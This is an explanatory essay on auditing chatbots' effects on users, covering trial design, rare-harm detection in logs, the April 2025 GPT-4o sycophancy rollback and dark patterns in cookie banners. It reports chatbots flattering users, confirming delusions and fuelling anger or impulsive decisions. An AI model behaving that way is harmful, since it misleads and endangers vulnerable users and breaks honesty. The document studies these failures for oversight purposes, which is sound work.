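Dropout can hide the harm a trial is designed to measure. Suppose the budgeting chatbot leaves 100 of 1,000 users worse off, and 80 of those 100 stop answering the surveys while everyone else continues. Of the 920 who remain, 20 are worse off, so the rate of harm appears to be 2.2% instead of 10%.

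In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, 91% of those who started finished, with no difference between the groups. Zhao and colleagues' final survey reached 76% of the two-week group but 66% of the one-day group, so the lasting reduction in loneliness is less certain than the reduction during the trial. Researchers can also cause dropout through their own rules. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial, had 992 people seek relationship advice from an AI on five consecutive days and excluded anyone who missed a day. People who are bored or upset by a chatbot are probably the most likely to miss a session.

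Longer studies usually lose more participants. *Living with AI Companions* lost most of its participants within about a year and used a Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each person was to return and adjusts the results accordingly. The correction works best when researchers know of a factor that affects whether people return but doesn't affect their wellbeing, and such a factor is hard to find.

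Participants may also use other chatbots. If a budgeting chatbot would move its users by 10 points, but only 90% of the assigned group use it and 30% of the control group use something equivalent, the measured difference is 10 × (0.9 − 0.3), or 6 points. About a third of Fang and colleagues' participants already used assistants other than ChatGPT more than a few times a week. Zhao and colleagues blocked more than 30 AI assistants to keep their groups apart. Most auditors can't do that, and they may not always want to. The 6-point difference understates the chatbot's effect on someone who uses it, but it is a fair estimate of the effect of adding one more chatbot where similar ones are already common.

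A company may update its model during a trial. If both groups use the same model, the comparison is still fair, but the result is an average of two versions, and a change in users' feelings in the third week could be due to the update. Kirk and colleagues avoided this by running a fixed copy of Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone can download, but it was much smaller than the leading commercial models. Even if the model stays the same during the trial, the company may have replaced it by the time the results appear. The UK trial ended in June 2025, and its paper came out that December.

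Finally, influence can spread from treated people to untreated ones. Suppose the budgeting chatbot persuades its users that the paid plan is worthwhile, raising their ratings by 10 points, and those users then persuade friends in the control group, whose ratings rise by 3. The measured effect is then 7 points instead of 10, even though the chatbot has influenced more people. Comparing the two groups also misses effects on people outside the trial. For example, when Zhao and colleagues' participants gave up AI, they started asking their friends and coworkers more questions.

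One remedy is to assign whole households, workplaces or campuses to the same condition. This requires more participants, because people in the same group resemble each other:

increase in sample size = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of people in each group and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 20 people per workplace and a correlation of 0.05, the trial would need almost twice as many participants.

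### When an early measure can stand in for a later one

A result measured after a day may not predict the result after six months, because early measures can overstate some effects and miss others. Kirk and colleagues' trial found both problems with the same system. First-session ratings overstated how engaging people would later find the warmer models, and a single conversation gave no sign of the wish for companionship that developed later. The researchers point out that AI companies usually train models on preferences collected from single interactions, which is when warmth appeals most.

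Suppose an auditor wants to predict how much the budgeting chatbot's users will have saved after six months from how confident they feel about money after one week. The prediction depends on this relationship:

later effect = effect on confidence × savings gained per point of confidence + effects by other routes

Among past users, each extra point of confidence went with $5 more in savings. A new version of the chatbot raises confidence by 10 points, so the auditor predicts a gain of $50. But suppose it also sells everyone a $6-a-month plan they don't need, which costs $36 over the six months. The real gain is $14. Early confidence can stand in for later savings only if the chatbot doesn't affect savings in some other important way.

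Raising confidence must also cause people to save more. If the two are linked only because organised people are both more confident and better at saving, flattering a disorganised user won't increase her savings, and users of the new version will end up $36 worse off. The early measure would look equally good whether or not confidence causes saving. The $5 figure, which came from earlier versions, must also apply to the new one. A designer who changes how the chatbot builds confidence may break the link between confidence and saving without noticing.

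Belief and behaviour are also unreliable proxies for other effects on users. Participants in Luettgau and colleagues' study followed the AI's advice but did not become measurably happier, so an auditor who treated acceptance of advice as a sign of benefit would have been wrong. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found that opinions can also be a poor guide to actions, even over a short period.

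Running many long trials would be the best way to check whether chatbots with larger early effects also have larger later ones. Researchers have completed only a handful so far, and these differ in their populations, models and outcomes. An auditor who has to rely on an early measure could follow a random subset of users for six months and withdraw the verdict if those users' savings don't match the prediction.

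## Finding rare and thinly spread harm in deployment data

Even a long trial is usually too small to find harm that affects very few people. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that a trial of 1,000 people will include no one who is harmed. After release, the developer has data on far more people than any trial could recruit, but most of these data only show what users did and can't establish whether the chatbot caused it.

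### Why averages and small samples miss it

Suppose a chatbot shifts the views of 2% of its users by 20 points on a 100-point scale and doesn't affect anyone else. The average shift is 0.02 × 20, or 0.4 points. If ratings have a standard deviation of 22, the usual formula for 80% power gives:

15.7 × 22² ÷ 0.4² ≈ 47,500 people per group

An auditor who ran such a large study might still dismiss the result, because an average of 0.4 points looks harmless and doesn't show that some users shifted a lot.

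An effect can also be tiny for every user but large in total. Suppose a shopping assistant gets each user to spend an extra 50 cents a month on things they don't need. Across a billion users, that adds up to $500 million a month. If monthly spending has a standard deviation of $200, an experiment would need about 2.5 million people per group to detect the effect.

Counting serious cases avoids the problem with averages, but a sample can contain no cases even when the harm affects some users. If a share *p* of users suffer the harm, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* users is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. An auditor who finds no cases among 3,000 users therefore can't rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000.

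OpenAI says that more than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (IT之家, 2026). At that scale, 1 in 1,000 users is a million people. The rule also depends on the auditor recognising every case and on the 3,000 people resembling ordinary users. If the auditor had excluded people with a history of mental illness, the result would be weak evidence about them.

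### What developers can observe

| Data | What they show | Evidence of cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | What users and the chatbot wrote | Not on their own |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Which replies users liked | Not on their own |
| Retention | How often users come back | Not on its own |
| Surveys linked to usage | How users feel and how they use the chatbot | Not on their own |
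| Staged rollout | What happens as an update reaches more users | Yes, if chance decides who gets it first |
| Holdout | How users who keep the old version compare with everyone else | Yes, if chance decides who keeps it |

The first four can support causal claims if the developer compares them between randomly assigned groups, as in an A/B test. Otherwise they are only descriptive. For example, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses aggregated data to show that people use ChatGPT more often and for more tasks over time. That could mean ChatGPT serves them well, that they have become dependent on it, or both.

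In a staged rollout, a company gives an update to a small share of users, looks for problems, and then extends it to everyone else. If paying customers or a single country get it first, those users may differ from the rest in ways unrelated to the update. Even a randomised rollout can only reveal effects that appear before the last users get the update, because after that nobody is left for comparison. A holdout keeps a random group on the old version for months, so it can also reveal delayed effects.

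### OpenAI's study of emotional use

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used 25 automated classifiers to check more than 3 million conversations for signs of things such as loneliness, dependence and affection, without anyone reading the conversations. They compared a random sample of users of ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

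Phang and colleagues then looked more closely at about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English. Even in this group, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The emotional conversations came mainly from the top tenth, and a few people triggered a classifier in more than half of their conversations. They warn that effects on such a small group may go unnoticed in an average or a sample of all users.

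Over three months, some power users' conversations became more emotional and others' became less so. The logs couldn't show whether ChatGPT or events in the users' lives caused these changes.

The study also shows how logs can mislead auditors about causes. In a preliminary sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most emotional cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text, probably because people who want an emotional conversation choose voice. When OpenAI and MIT randomly assigned people to voice or text in their month-long trial, they found no clear evidence that voice users expressed more emotion.

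The researchers could also link 4,076 survey responses to users' conversations. People who considered ChatGPT a friend expressed affection and sought support in more of their conversations. However, only about 400 respondents had held enough conversations in English. The survey also appeared only on the website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones.

This study gave safety researchers the idea of encouraging people to take a break from very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, that OpenAI had never studied emotional attachment to ChatGPT before. They also report that some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and that the company did not pursue the idea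 until months later, after reports of severe harm.

### Estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many people show signs of a crisis or of strong attachment in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
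|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong to more than one category. The estimates are of how many users showed such signs, not how many ChatGPT harmed. Many people have crises without ever using a chatbot, and some may turn to ChatGPT because they are already in one.

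Rates this low are also very sensitive to classifier errors. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, a classifier that wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else will produce more false positives than true ones. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its later figures may not be comparable.

OpenAI also estimated that its latest update had reduced unsatisfactory replies in these areas by 65% to 80%. This estimate measures what ChatGPT wrote, not whether its users were better off. The clinicians who rated the replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

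OpenAI noted in a later statement that warning signs can be spread across many messages. The statement was about "safety summaries", a feature meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that only become clear over time. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the feature, so preference data from such chats would give a developer no reason to add it, even if it helped someone in danger a great deal.

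Classifiers can find individual cases that a survey would miss. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the conversations of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had convinced over nearly a month that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler's *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress when such cases began. Someone also has to act on the flags, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that couldn't keep up with the disturbing messages.

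### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. It defines a conversation as disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. Transcripts seldom reveal what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly rated each conversation's potential to disempower. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the potential of the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

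| Category | Example of severe potential | Rate of severe potential | Rate of signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgment distortion | A user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Action distortion | A user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

The researchers also looked for signs of actual disempowerment in conversations with moderate potential for it, so the last column isn't a subset of the one before it. These signs included acting on a false belief and regretting a message Claude had written. The rates are probably underestimates, since many people never return to tell a chatbot that its advice went wrong.

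A random sample of 3,000 conversations would contain only about two with severe potential for reality distortion, while 1.5 million contain more than 1,000. With the larger sample, the researchers could see where the problem was concentrated. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, which lowered the overall rate.

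Claude invented facts in a minority of the reality distortion cases. More often, it enthusiastically agreed with something the user already believed, such as that relatives were conspiring against them.

To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted or made judgments against their own values, probably because many of these users expressed regret. Ratings can therefore help auditors find harm that users have noticed, but auditors who rely on them may mistake unnoticed harm for good service.

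This doesn't show that people prefer to be disempowered, because the users chose what to talk about and whether to leave a rating, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose over the year, particularly from around June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had just come out, but the rise was gradual, and users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. If Anthropic had kept a random group of users on the older models, it could have separated the effect of the new models from most other changes.

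This is in effect a very large technique audit with some evidence about outcomes. Opus's ratings were within one severity level of a human's more than 95% of the time, a lenient standard, since confusing mild with moderate counts as success. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether someone became more dependent over several months.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

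In April 2025, OpenAI ran a randomised test on real users and still released a model that it had to withdraw within days. The update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

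OpenAI narrowed its candidates to a handful and A/B tested them on small groups of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a version called HH internally did best, because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back every day. The results of the company's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy.

The people who tested the model by hand were less happy with it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. The New York Times account, which is more critical of the company, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and flatter users, and that three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel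 to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI chose to rely on good numbers over a few experts' impressions. It began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. Users immediately complained about absurd flattery. When one of them jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

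Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Chief executive Sam Altman had already acknowledged that this version, from late March, was also too sycophantic, but OpenAI didn't want to lose the version's improvements in maths, science and coding.

The A/B test was good evidence that HH made people come back more often, but OpenAI had no measure of whether coming back was good for them. Running the same test on more people would have made the company more confident in the wrong decision. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first explanation, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

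A technique audit would probably have done better here, because OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged sycophancy and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. But such an audit can find only problems that someone has thought to list. The expert testers noticed something wrong without a specific test, though their impressions were easier to overrule than a test result.

Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let problems with a model's behaviour or personality block a release, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence of them is qualitative. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests, try some models on volunteers before release and announce even subtle updates.

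Retention was still a goal, though. In October 2025, after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo included a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI later announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026. Only 0.1% of users still chose it every day, but Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. Some of them protested that the newer model was cold.

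### Better ways to look for rare harm

If an auditor can guess which users are most at risk, a study can be much smaller. Suppose the 2% of users who shift by 20 points are all among the heaviest-using 10%. Then a fifth of heavy users are affected, and their average shift as a group is 4 points, compared with 0.4 across all users. A study needs only about 475 heavy users per arm to detect a shift of that size. A study that sampled from all users would need about 4,750 people per arm to include that many heavy users.

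The auditor has to name the subgroup before seeing the results, because a search through 20 unrelated subgroups has a 64% chance of turning up a "significant" effect by luck. Teenagers are an obvious group to name in advance. In October 2026, OpenAI released its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). But an auditor who names subgroups in advance may miss harm to people nobody had worried about.

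Oversampling means recruiting more people from the group at risk, as Phang and colleagues did with power users. In the example, the auditor could recruit 950 heavy users in total but might have to screen 9,500 people to find them. To estimate the effect on all users, the auditor must weight the result by the group's share of users, which gives 4 × 0.1, or 0.4 points. Oversampling also exposes a larger number of vulnerable people to a chatbot that may harm them. The auditor can still miss harm if a model has learned in training to manipulate only a few susceptible users whom the auditor can't recognise.

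A randomised holdout can detect harm without a guess about who is at risk. Suppose a developer keeps 200,000 users on the old model while 100 million get the new one. If the share of users with signs of a crisis is 0.10% on the old model and 0.12% on the new one, the developer has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Across the 100 million, that difference is 20,000 more people with signs of a crisis.

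The developer has to keep the old model running, though, and may be withholding a safety improvement from people in the holdout. Comparing logs can also be misleading, because a warmer model might get people to talk more openly about their distress without making them more distressed. Phang and colleagues think users should be able to opt in to any experiment concerning their emotional wellbeing, but people who opt in may not be the ones most at risk.

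Surveys could help distinguish distress from openness if the developer sent the same questions to random samples of both groups and linked the answers to usage. But surveys take users' time and reduce their privacy, and missing answers can hide harm, just as dropout can in a long trial. The developer could follow up intensively with a small random sample of those who didn't reply. This is slow and expensive, but it shows how much they differ from those who did.

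### When everyone's views move together

Comparing individual users can't reveal every kind of harm, even with perfect data. Suppose the budgeting chatbot advises a million users to move their savings out of a small bank because another bank pays half a percentage point more. The advice is good for each user, and a trial with 2,000 users would show that they earned more interest. But if all million users followed it in the same week, the bank could collapse and hurt people who have never used the chatbot.

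Shared advice can also make a population's judgment worse without making any individual less accurate on average. Suppose 1,000 people each estimate something on a 100-point scale, and their errors have a standard deviation of 22 points. The typical error of the group's average is:

22 × √(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × ρ)

Here *n* is the number of people and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If people make independent mistakes, ρ is 0 and the group's average is typically off by 0.7 points. If they all consult the same chatbot and ρ rises to 0.05, the average is typically off by about 5 points, even though each person's typical error is still 22. To find the problem, an auditor would need to check whether users had started to make the same mistakes, because their individual accuracy would not have changed.

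A/B tests are particularly bad at finding an influence that both versions share. If the old and new versions of a chatbot favour the same side of a political question, users of both will shift the same way and the test will show no difference. People who don't use AI are a better comparison group, but they are becoming rare, and many of them read articles and talk to friends influenced by AI.

A single AI system could influence many people in the same way. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical advice is now the most common type of ChatGPT request, at 28.1%. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI noted how many people depended on a single system for guidance and conceded that one default personality couldn't suit all of its 500 million weekly users.

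Sharma and colleagues suggest that if people who let AI make value judgments for them work faster than people who don't, employers and audiences may come to favour their work. More of the economy and culture would then gradually reflect values that few people had chosen, even if no single conversation looked alarming. This is speculative, and their study of individual conversations wasn't designed to test it.

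Researchers have to compare whole communities to look for such changes. A company could introduce a feature in randomly chosen cities at different times and track local opinion, the variety of views and what people buy. This would capture influence that spreads between neighbours, but 40 cities provide only 40 units to compare, however many millions of people live in them. It would also miss influence that spreads nationally. If a chatbot reaches every country at once, researchers can only compare the world before and after its release, and much else will have changed over that period.

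## How interface designers responded when dark patterns were banned

Regulators have been banning dark patterns in ordinary interfaces since at least 2008, and each ban is a rough natural experiment on a technique list. Companies that profit from a banned tactic can respond in four ways. Suppose a regulator bans false deadlines in the budgeting chatbot's messages:

| Response | What the company does | Result of a technique audit | Subscriptions |
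|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Drops the deadlines | Pass | Fall, if the deadlines worked |
| Open violation | Keeps inventing deadlines | Fail | Stay the same |
| Weaker version | Says the discount "may not last" | Depends on the list's wording | May fall a little |
| Substitution | Starts describing the free spreadsheet half-heartedly | Pass | May not fall at all |

An auditor who checks only for listed dark patterns can't tell whether designers dropped a banned pattern or replaced it with an unlisted one, because both designs pass. To demonstrate substitution, researchers have to show that the ban caused the new tactic to spread and that the new tactic affects users in a similar way to the old one. The fullest evidence comes from cookie banners, the notices that ask website visitors for permission to track them.

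### Cookie banners before enforcement

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 and requires consent to be freely given. Sixteen months later, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, examined 680 popular UK websites that used ready-made consent banners from one of five leading suppliers. They set three minimum conditions based on EU law: visitors had to consent through a clear action, rejecting everything had to take no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box could be ticked in advance.

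Only 11.8% of the sites met all three conditions. About a third treated actions like scrolling or just visiting the site as consent. More than half had pre-ticked boxes, and only 12.6% made rejecting as easy as accepting. At this stage, most sites openly violated the law, although some owners may have just set up their banners badly.

To measure the effect of these designs, the researchers had 40 US residents install a browser extension that displayed various banners during their everyday browsing. Most participants were students, and the researchers recruited mainly through a computer science mailing list. Removing the reject button from the first page raised acceptance by 22 percentage points for pop-ups that blocked the page and by 23.1 points for banners that didn't. The French data protection authority cited the same 23.1-point figure in its decision against Facebook, apparently relying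 on this small sample. However, *SoK* (2023), a review of research on internet privacy rules, cites two studies and gives a similar range of 20 to 30 points.

People's clicks also didn't always reflect what they wanted. Of the 30 participants whose answers the paper breaks down, 11 at least somewhat disagreed that their choices matched their ideal privacy settings.

### The French fines and the spread of reject buttons

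The French authority, CNIL, published new cookie guidelines in October 2020 and gave websites until the end of March 2021 to follow them. It then sent 94 formal notices, according to DataGuidance's *France*. On December 31, 2021, it fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. Google announced a new banner the following April and changed its design across the EU.

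For *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026), Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout the period, the share offering a reject option rose from 2.9% in September 2018 to 30.7% in September 2024.

In *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2025) found a much higher rate three months later. Of the banners they sampled on EU websites, 60.6% had accept and reject buttons on the first page. They labelled fresh screenshots by hand, whereas Dimova and colleagues used software on archived pages that often failed to load the banner. The current level is therefore uncertain, but both studies point to a large improvement since 2018.

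Nouwens and colleagues' experiment allows a rough estimate of how much that improvement lowers acceptance. If the share of banners with an equally easy reject button rises from 13% to 61%, and the button lowers acceptance by 22 percentage points, average acceptance falls by (0.61 − 0.13) × 22, or about 11 points. This is only an illustration, since the three numbers come from different groups of websites and people. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) reports that real visitors to sites using one consent platform rejected all cookies in 20% of cases when the banner had a "reject all" button.

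The ban on pre-ticked boxes looks even more successful. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box isn't valid consent. Grossman and colleagues found such boxes in 1.3% of EU banners, which they compare with 56.2% of sites in Nouwens and colleagues' earlier study. The drop is partly because the earlier figure includes boxes on later settings pages, while the newer one covers only the first page.

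Even so, clearing the first page matters, because 93% of interactions in Nouwens and colleagues' experiment never went beyond it. Pre-ticking is also unusually effective. Nouwens and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Utz and colleagues in which acceptance rose from 0.16% to 83.55% when the options were already selected.

### Whether enforcement caused the change

CNIL's *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023) concludes that the authority's own action plan had a substantial impact. Dimova and colleagues' data partly support this. In France, compliance rose by about 16% by March 2022, soon after the fines, and by a further 22% by September. The researchers saw no similar rise after CNIL published its recommendation or when the grace period ended, which suggests that the fines had more effect than the advice. But only 81 French sites had a banner throughout, so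 a 16% change represents about 13 sites. One of the study's authors also works for CNIL.

Other countries make a poor control group because their websites changed too. Grossman and colleagues report that Berens and colleagues visited 389 German websites twice, a year apart, and found that the share of banners with both buttons on the first page rose from 15.3% to 47.8%. Some of this rise may be a response to the French fines, in which case comparing France with Germany would understate the fines' effect.

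Private complaints also put pressure on websites. In May 2021, the privacy campaign group noyb sent draft complaints to about 500 sites that used banners from OneTrust, a large consent platform. Dimova and colleagues write that 42% of these sites had fixed their problems by August. But noyb still filed 422 formal complaints that month, so many of the repairs were probably partial. The threat of a complaint may have mattered, since *SoK* reports that only telling websites their banners break the rules doesn't consistently improve the banners.

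Across 23 countries, Dimova and colleagues found that compliance correlated with the number of enforcement cases (0.42) and more strongly with whether the national regulator had published guidance (0.62). This seems to contradict the French timeline, in which guidance had no visible effect. But the correlations may arise because countries that care more about privacy have both better banners and more active regulators. The guidance measure is also crude, because Austria and Belgium count as having guidance even though theirs appeared only in 2023, near the end of the period.

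Better evidence that the law affects design comes from Grossman and colleagues, who visited the same websites from internet addresses in Paris and New York. Among websites based outside the EU, 48.4% of the banners shown in Paris were fully compliant, compared with 13.5% of those shown in New York. Many of the sites showed no banner in New York. Counting every site, with or without a banner, about 18% showed a compliant one in Paris and 2.5% did in New York. The sites' owners and business models were the same in both cases, so the difference is hard to explain without the law. However, the comparison can't show which ruling or fine was responsible.

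### Reject buttons that are easy to overlook

A website can add a reject button but make it hard to notice. Grossman and colleagues used a computer vision model to estimate how strongly each button attracts attention. Of the 894 banners they considered compliant, the accept button stood out clearly from the others on 38%, while the reject button stood out most on only 7.6%.

The accept button dominated more often on EU websites (42.4%) than on others (28.6%). Grossman and colleagues suggest that EU sites have turned to subtler tactics because they can no longer use cruder ones. That is plausible, but they measured the banners only once, so they can't show that highlighting increased after the fines. Highlighting was already common before the fines. A 2021 study of the top 500 German websites by Krisam and colleagues found visual nudging on 86% of those with a reject option (cited in Bećirović,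 Dao and colleagues, 2026, *Senseful Consense*).

Switching to a better detector can also create a false trend. When Grossman and colleagues applied an older method, which considers only the contrast between buttons, they found highlighting on 27% of the same banners. If one team had used the older method in 2022 and another the newer one in 2024, highlighting would have appeared to rise by 11 points even if no website had changed its design.

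Researchers also disagree about whether highlighting works. *Cookiescanner* (Gundelach and Herrmann, 2023) describes one set of experiments in which highlighted buttons influenced people and two later studies in which colour had no clear effect, perhaps because people had grown used to it. But one of the later studies found that showing the reject option as a text link instead of a button had a strong effect. An auditor who counted both tactics as "visual nudging" would give a fairly harmless design the same score as a powerful one.

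### Tracking people who refuse

Some websites provide a reject button but still track people who click it. Clarke and Mehrnezhad (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility*, cite a study of 97,000 websites by Bouhoula and colleagues, in which 65.4% of sites with a reject option still placed analytics or advertising cookies after a refusal. They also report that the study found 90.2% of the sites broke at least one GDPR requirement, but Dimova and colleagues give its figure as 72.2%.

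Ignoring a user's refusal is a violation that an auditor can't see by looking at the consent banner. The auditor has to click "reject" and record what the website does next, much as an effect auditor follows users after a conversation. The practice may not be a response to enforcement, because Matte and colleagues had already found consent platforms ignoring people's choices in 2019.

Declining a notice still seems to protect people somewhat. In May 2026, Clarke and Mehrnezhad tested 2,061 websites from the UK and found that accepting a notice increased tracker activity fivefold on average. A third of the notices they found had no direct way to refuse, and another 17% had one but made it less prominent.

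Large companies also continue to break the rules after well-publicised fines. CNIL's *Cookies and tracking devices* reports that in September 2025 the authority fined Google again, this time €325 million, and fined the fashion retailer Shein €150 million for placing cookies without consent.

### Nine patterns described as new

The strongest claim of substitution comes from Singh, Jin and Kim (2026), in *When the Abyss Looks Back*. They argue that dark patterns in cookie banners have evolved to evade regulation and that the ten categories used in earlier research are now outdated. Their software checked 14,000 websites for those ten and for nine "newly evolved" patterns. It found 838 banners in the EU part of the sample:

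| Pattern described as new | Share of EU banners |
|---|---|
| No plain definition of cookies | 99.9% |
| Refusing takes more clicks than accepting | 62% |
| No stated purpose for the cookies | 51% |
| Cookies placed before consent | 45% |
| No way to withdraw consent | 43% |
| Withdrawing consent is difficult | 33% |
| Cookies remain after refusal | 23% |
| Unclear legal basis | 20% |
| A fee for refusing | 9% |

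The paper gives 57% for difficult withdrawal in the EU, apparently because that figure leaves out sites where withdrawal was impossible.

The paper's own comparison with earlier research shows that previous studies had already measured most of these patterns or similar ones. Nouwens and colleagues found in 2019 that rejecting took more effort than accepting on the great majority of sites, so that pattern may well have become less common. The most frequent item on the list is an omission rather than a new tactic, since the software flags any banner that lacks one of a dozen set phrases explaining what a cookie is. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the law doesn't always require an explanation.

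The evidence that older patterns have disappeared is also doubtful. Five of the ten older patterns were recorded at exactly 0% in every region, including highlighted accept buttons and reject options hidden behind a second page. That is hard to reconcile with the 62% of EU banners on which refusing took extra clicks. The paper also describes a current banner as having an ambiguous close button, another pattern recorded at 0%. Singh and colleagues published accuracy figures for seven of the nine newer patterns but none of the older ones, so the zeros may be detection failures.

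They also use four pairs of old and current banners to illustrate how banners have changed, but they didn't run the same software on a large set of websites before and after a ban. Their results show that many banners have problems the older list doesn't cover, which is a good reason to update the list, but not that websites adopted these designs to replace banned ones.

Charging people to refuse tracking is the best candidate for a case where designers really did replace a banned technique with a new one. "Cookie paywalls" let visitors refuse tracking only if they pay, and two of Singh and colleagues' examples charge €4 and €36. Grossman and colleagues found these paywalls on 6.3% of EU websites and on no others. The first study of cookie paywalls, in 2022, had found them on 0.7% of 2,800 sites, although the samples differ. Once people can easily refuse tracking, charging them to refuse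 is an obvious way to recover the lost income. It is debatable whether cookie paywalls are a dark pattern, because a clearly stated price doesn't prevent anyone from thinking about the choice. Their legality is also disputed.

A lawful design can replace a banned dark pattern without anyone planning it. Dimova and colleagues note that some consent platforms offer "consent optimization" and A/B tests of banner designs. A website owner who tests only lawful designs and keeps the one with the most acceptances may end up with an effective substitute.

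### Airline insurance and bank overdrafts

Two older cases show substitution more clearly, though with less data. Since 2008, EU law has required airlines to sell optional extras on an opt-in basis, which rules out a pre-ticked box for travel insurance. For a time, Ryanair instead asked passengers to select their country of residence in the insurance section of its booking page. Anyone who didn't want insurance had to find the option to decline among the countries in the drop-down list, so refusing was still difficult even though no box was pre-ticked. This was only one airline, and the design alone doesn't show how many passengers bought insurance by mistake.

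The second case is a 2010 US Federal Reserve rule that barred banks from charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and one-off debit card payments unless the customer had opted in. Many banks had previously enrolled customers automatically. In *When Nudges Fail* (2013), Willis, the law professor who proposed testing what customers understand, argues that banks undermined the new default by persuading people to leave it, and that the people who left may have been those it would have helped most.

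Willis expects a protective default to fail when companies have a strong motive to oppose it and can reach customers directly, and when customers find the choice confusing and are unsure what they want. All four conditions could easily hold when a budgeting chatbot talks to someone who has just overdrawn her account.

The overdraft rule still did some good. In 2017, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued TCF National Bank, alleging that it had misled customers about overdraft services. The bureau said about 66% of the bank's customers had opted in, more than three times the rate at other banks. That implies that fewer than a quarter of customers elsewhere had opted in, so most kept the protection. A default can therefore work reasonably well across an industry even if a determined company gets most of its own customers to give it up.

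### India's list and American subscriptions

The results of India's 2023 list are hard to judge. In 2024, the Advertising Standards Council of India, an industry body, reported that 52 of 53 popular apps used at least one deceptive pattern, which suggests that the list alone didn't lead to widespread compliance. In November 2025, after the government had told platforms to audit themselves, 26 companies declared their platforms free of dark patterns. These declarations may reflect real improvements, but the companies were reporting on themselves. To establish whether practices improved, an independent auditor would need to check the same apps with the same method at both dates, and also look for unlisted tactics.

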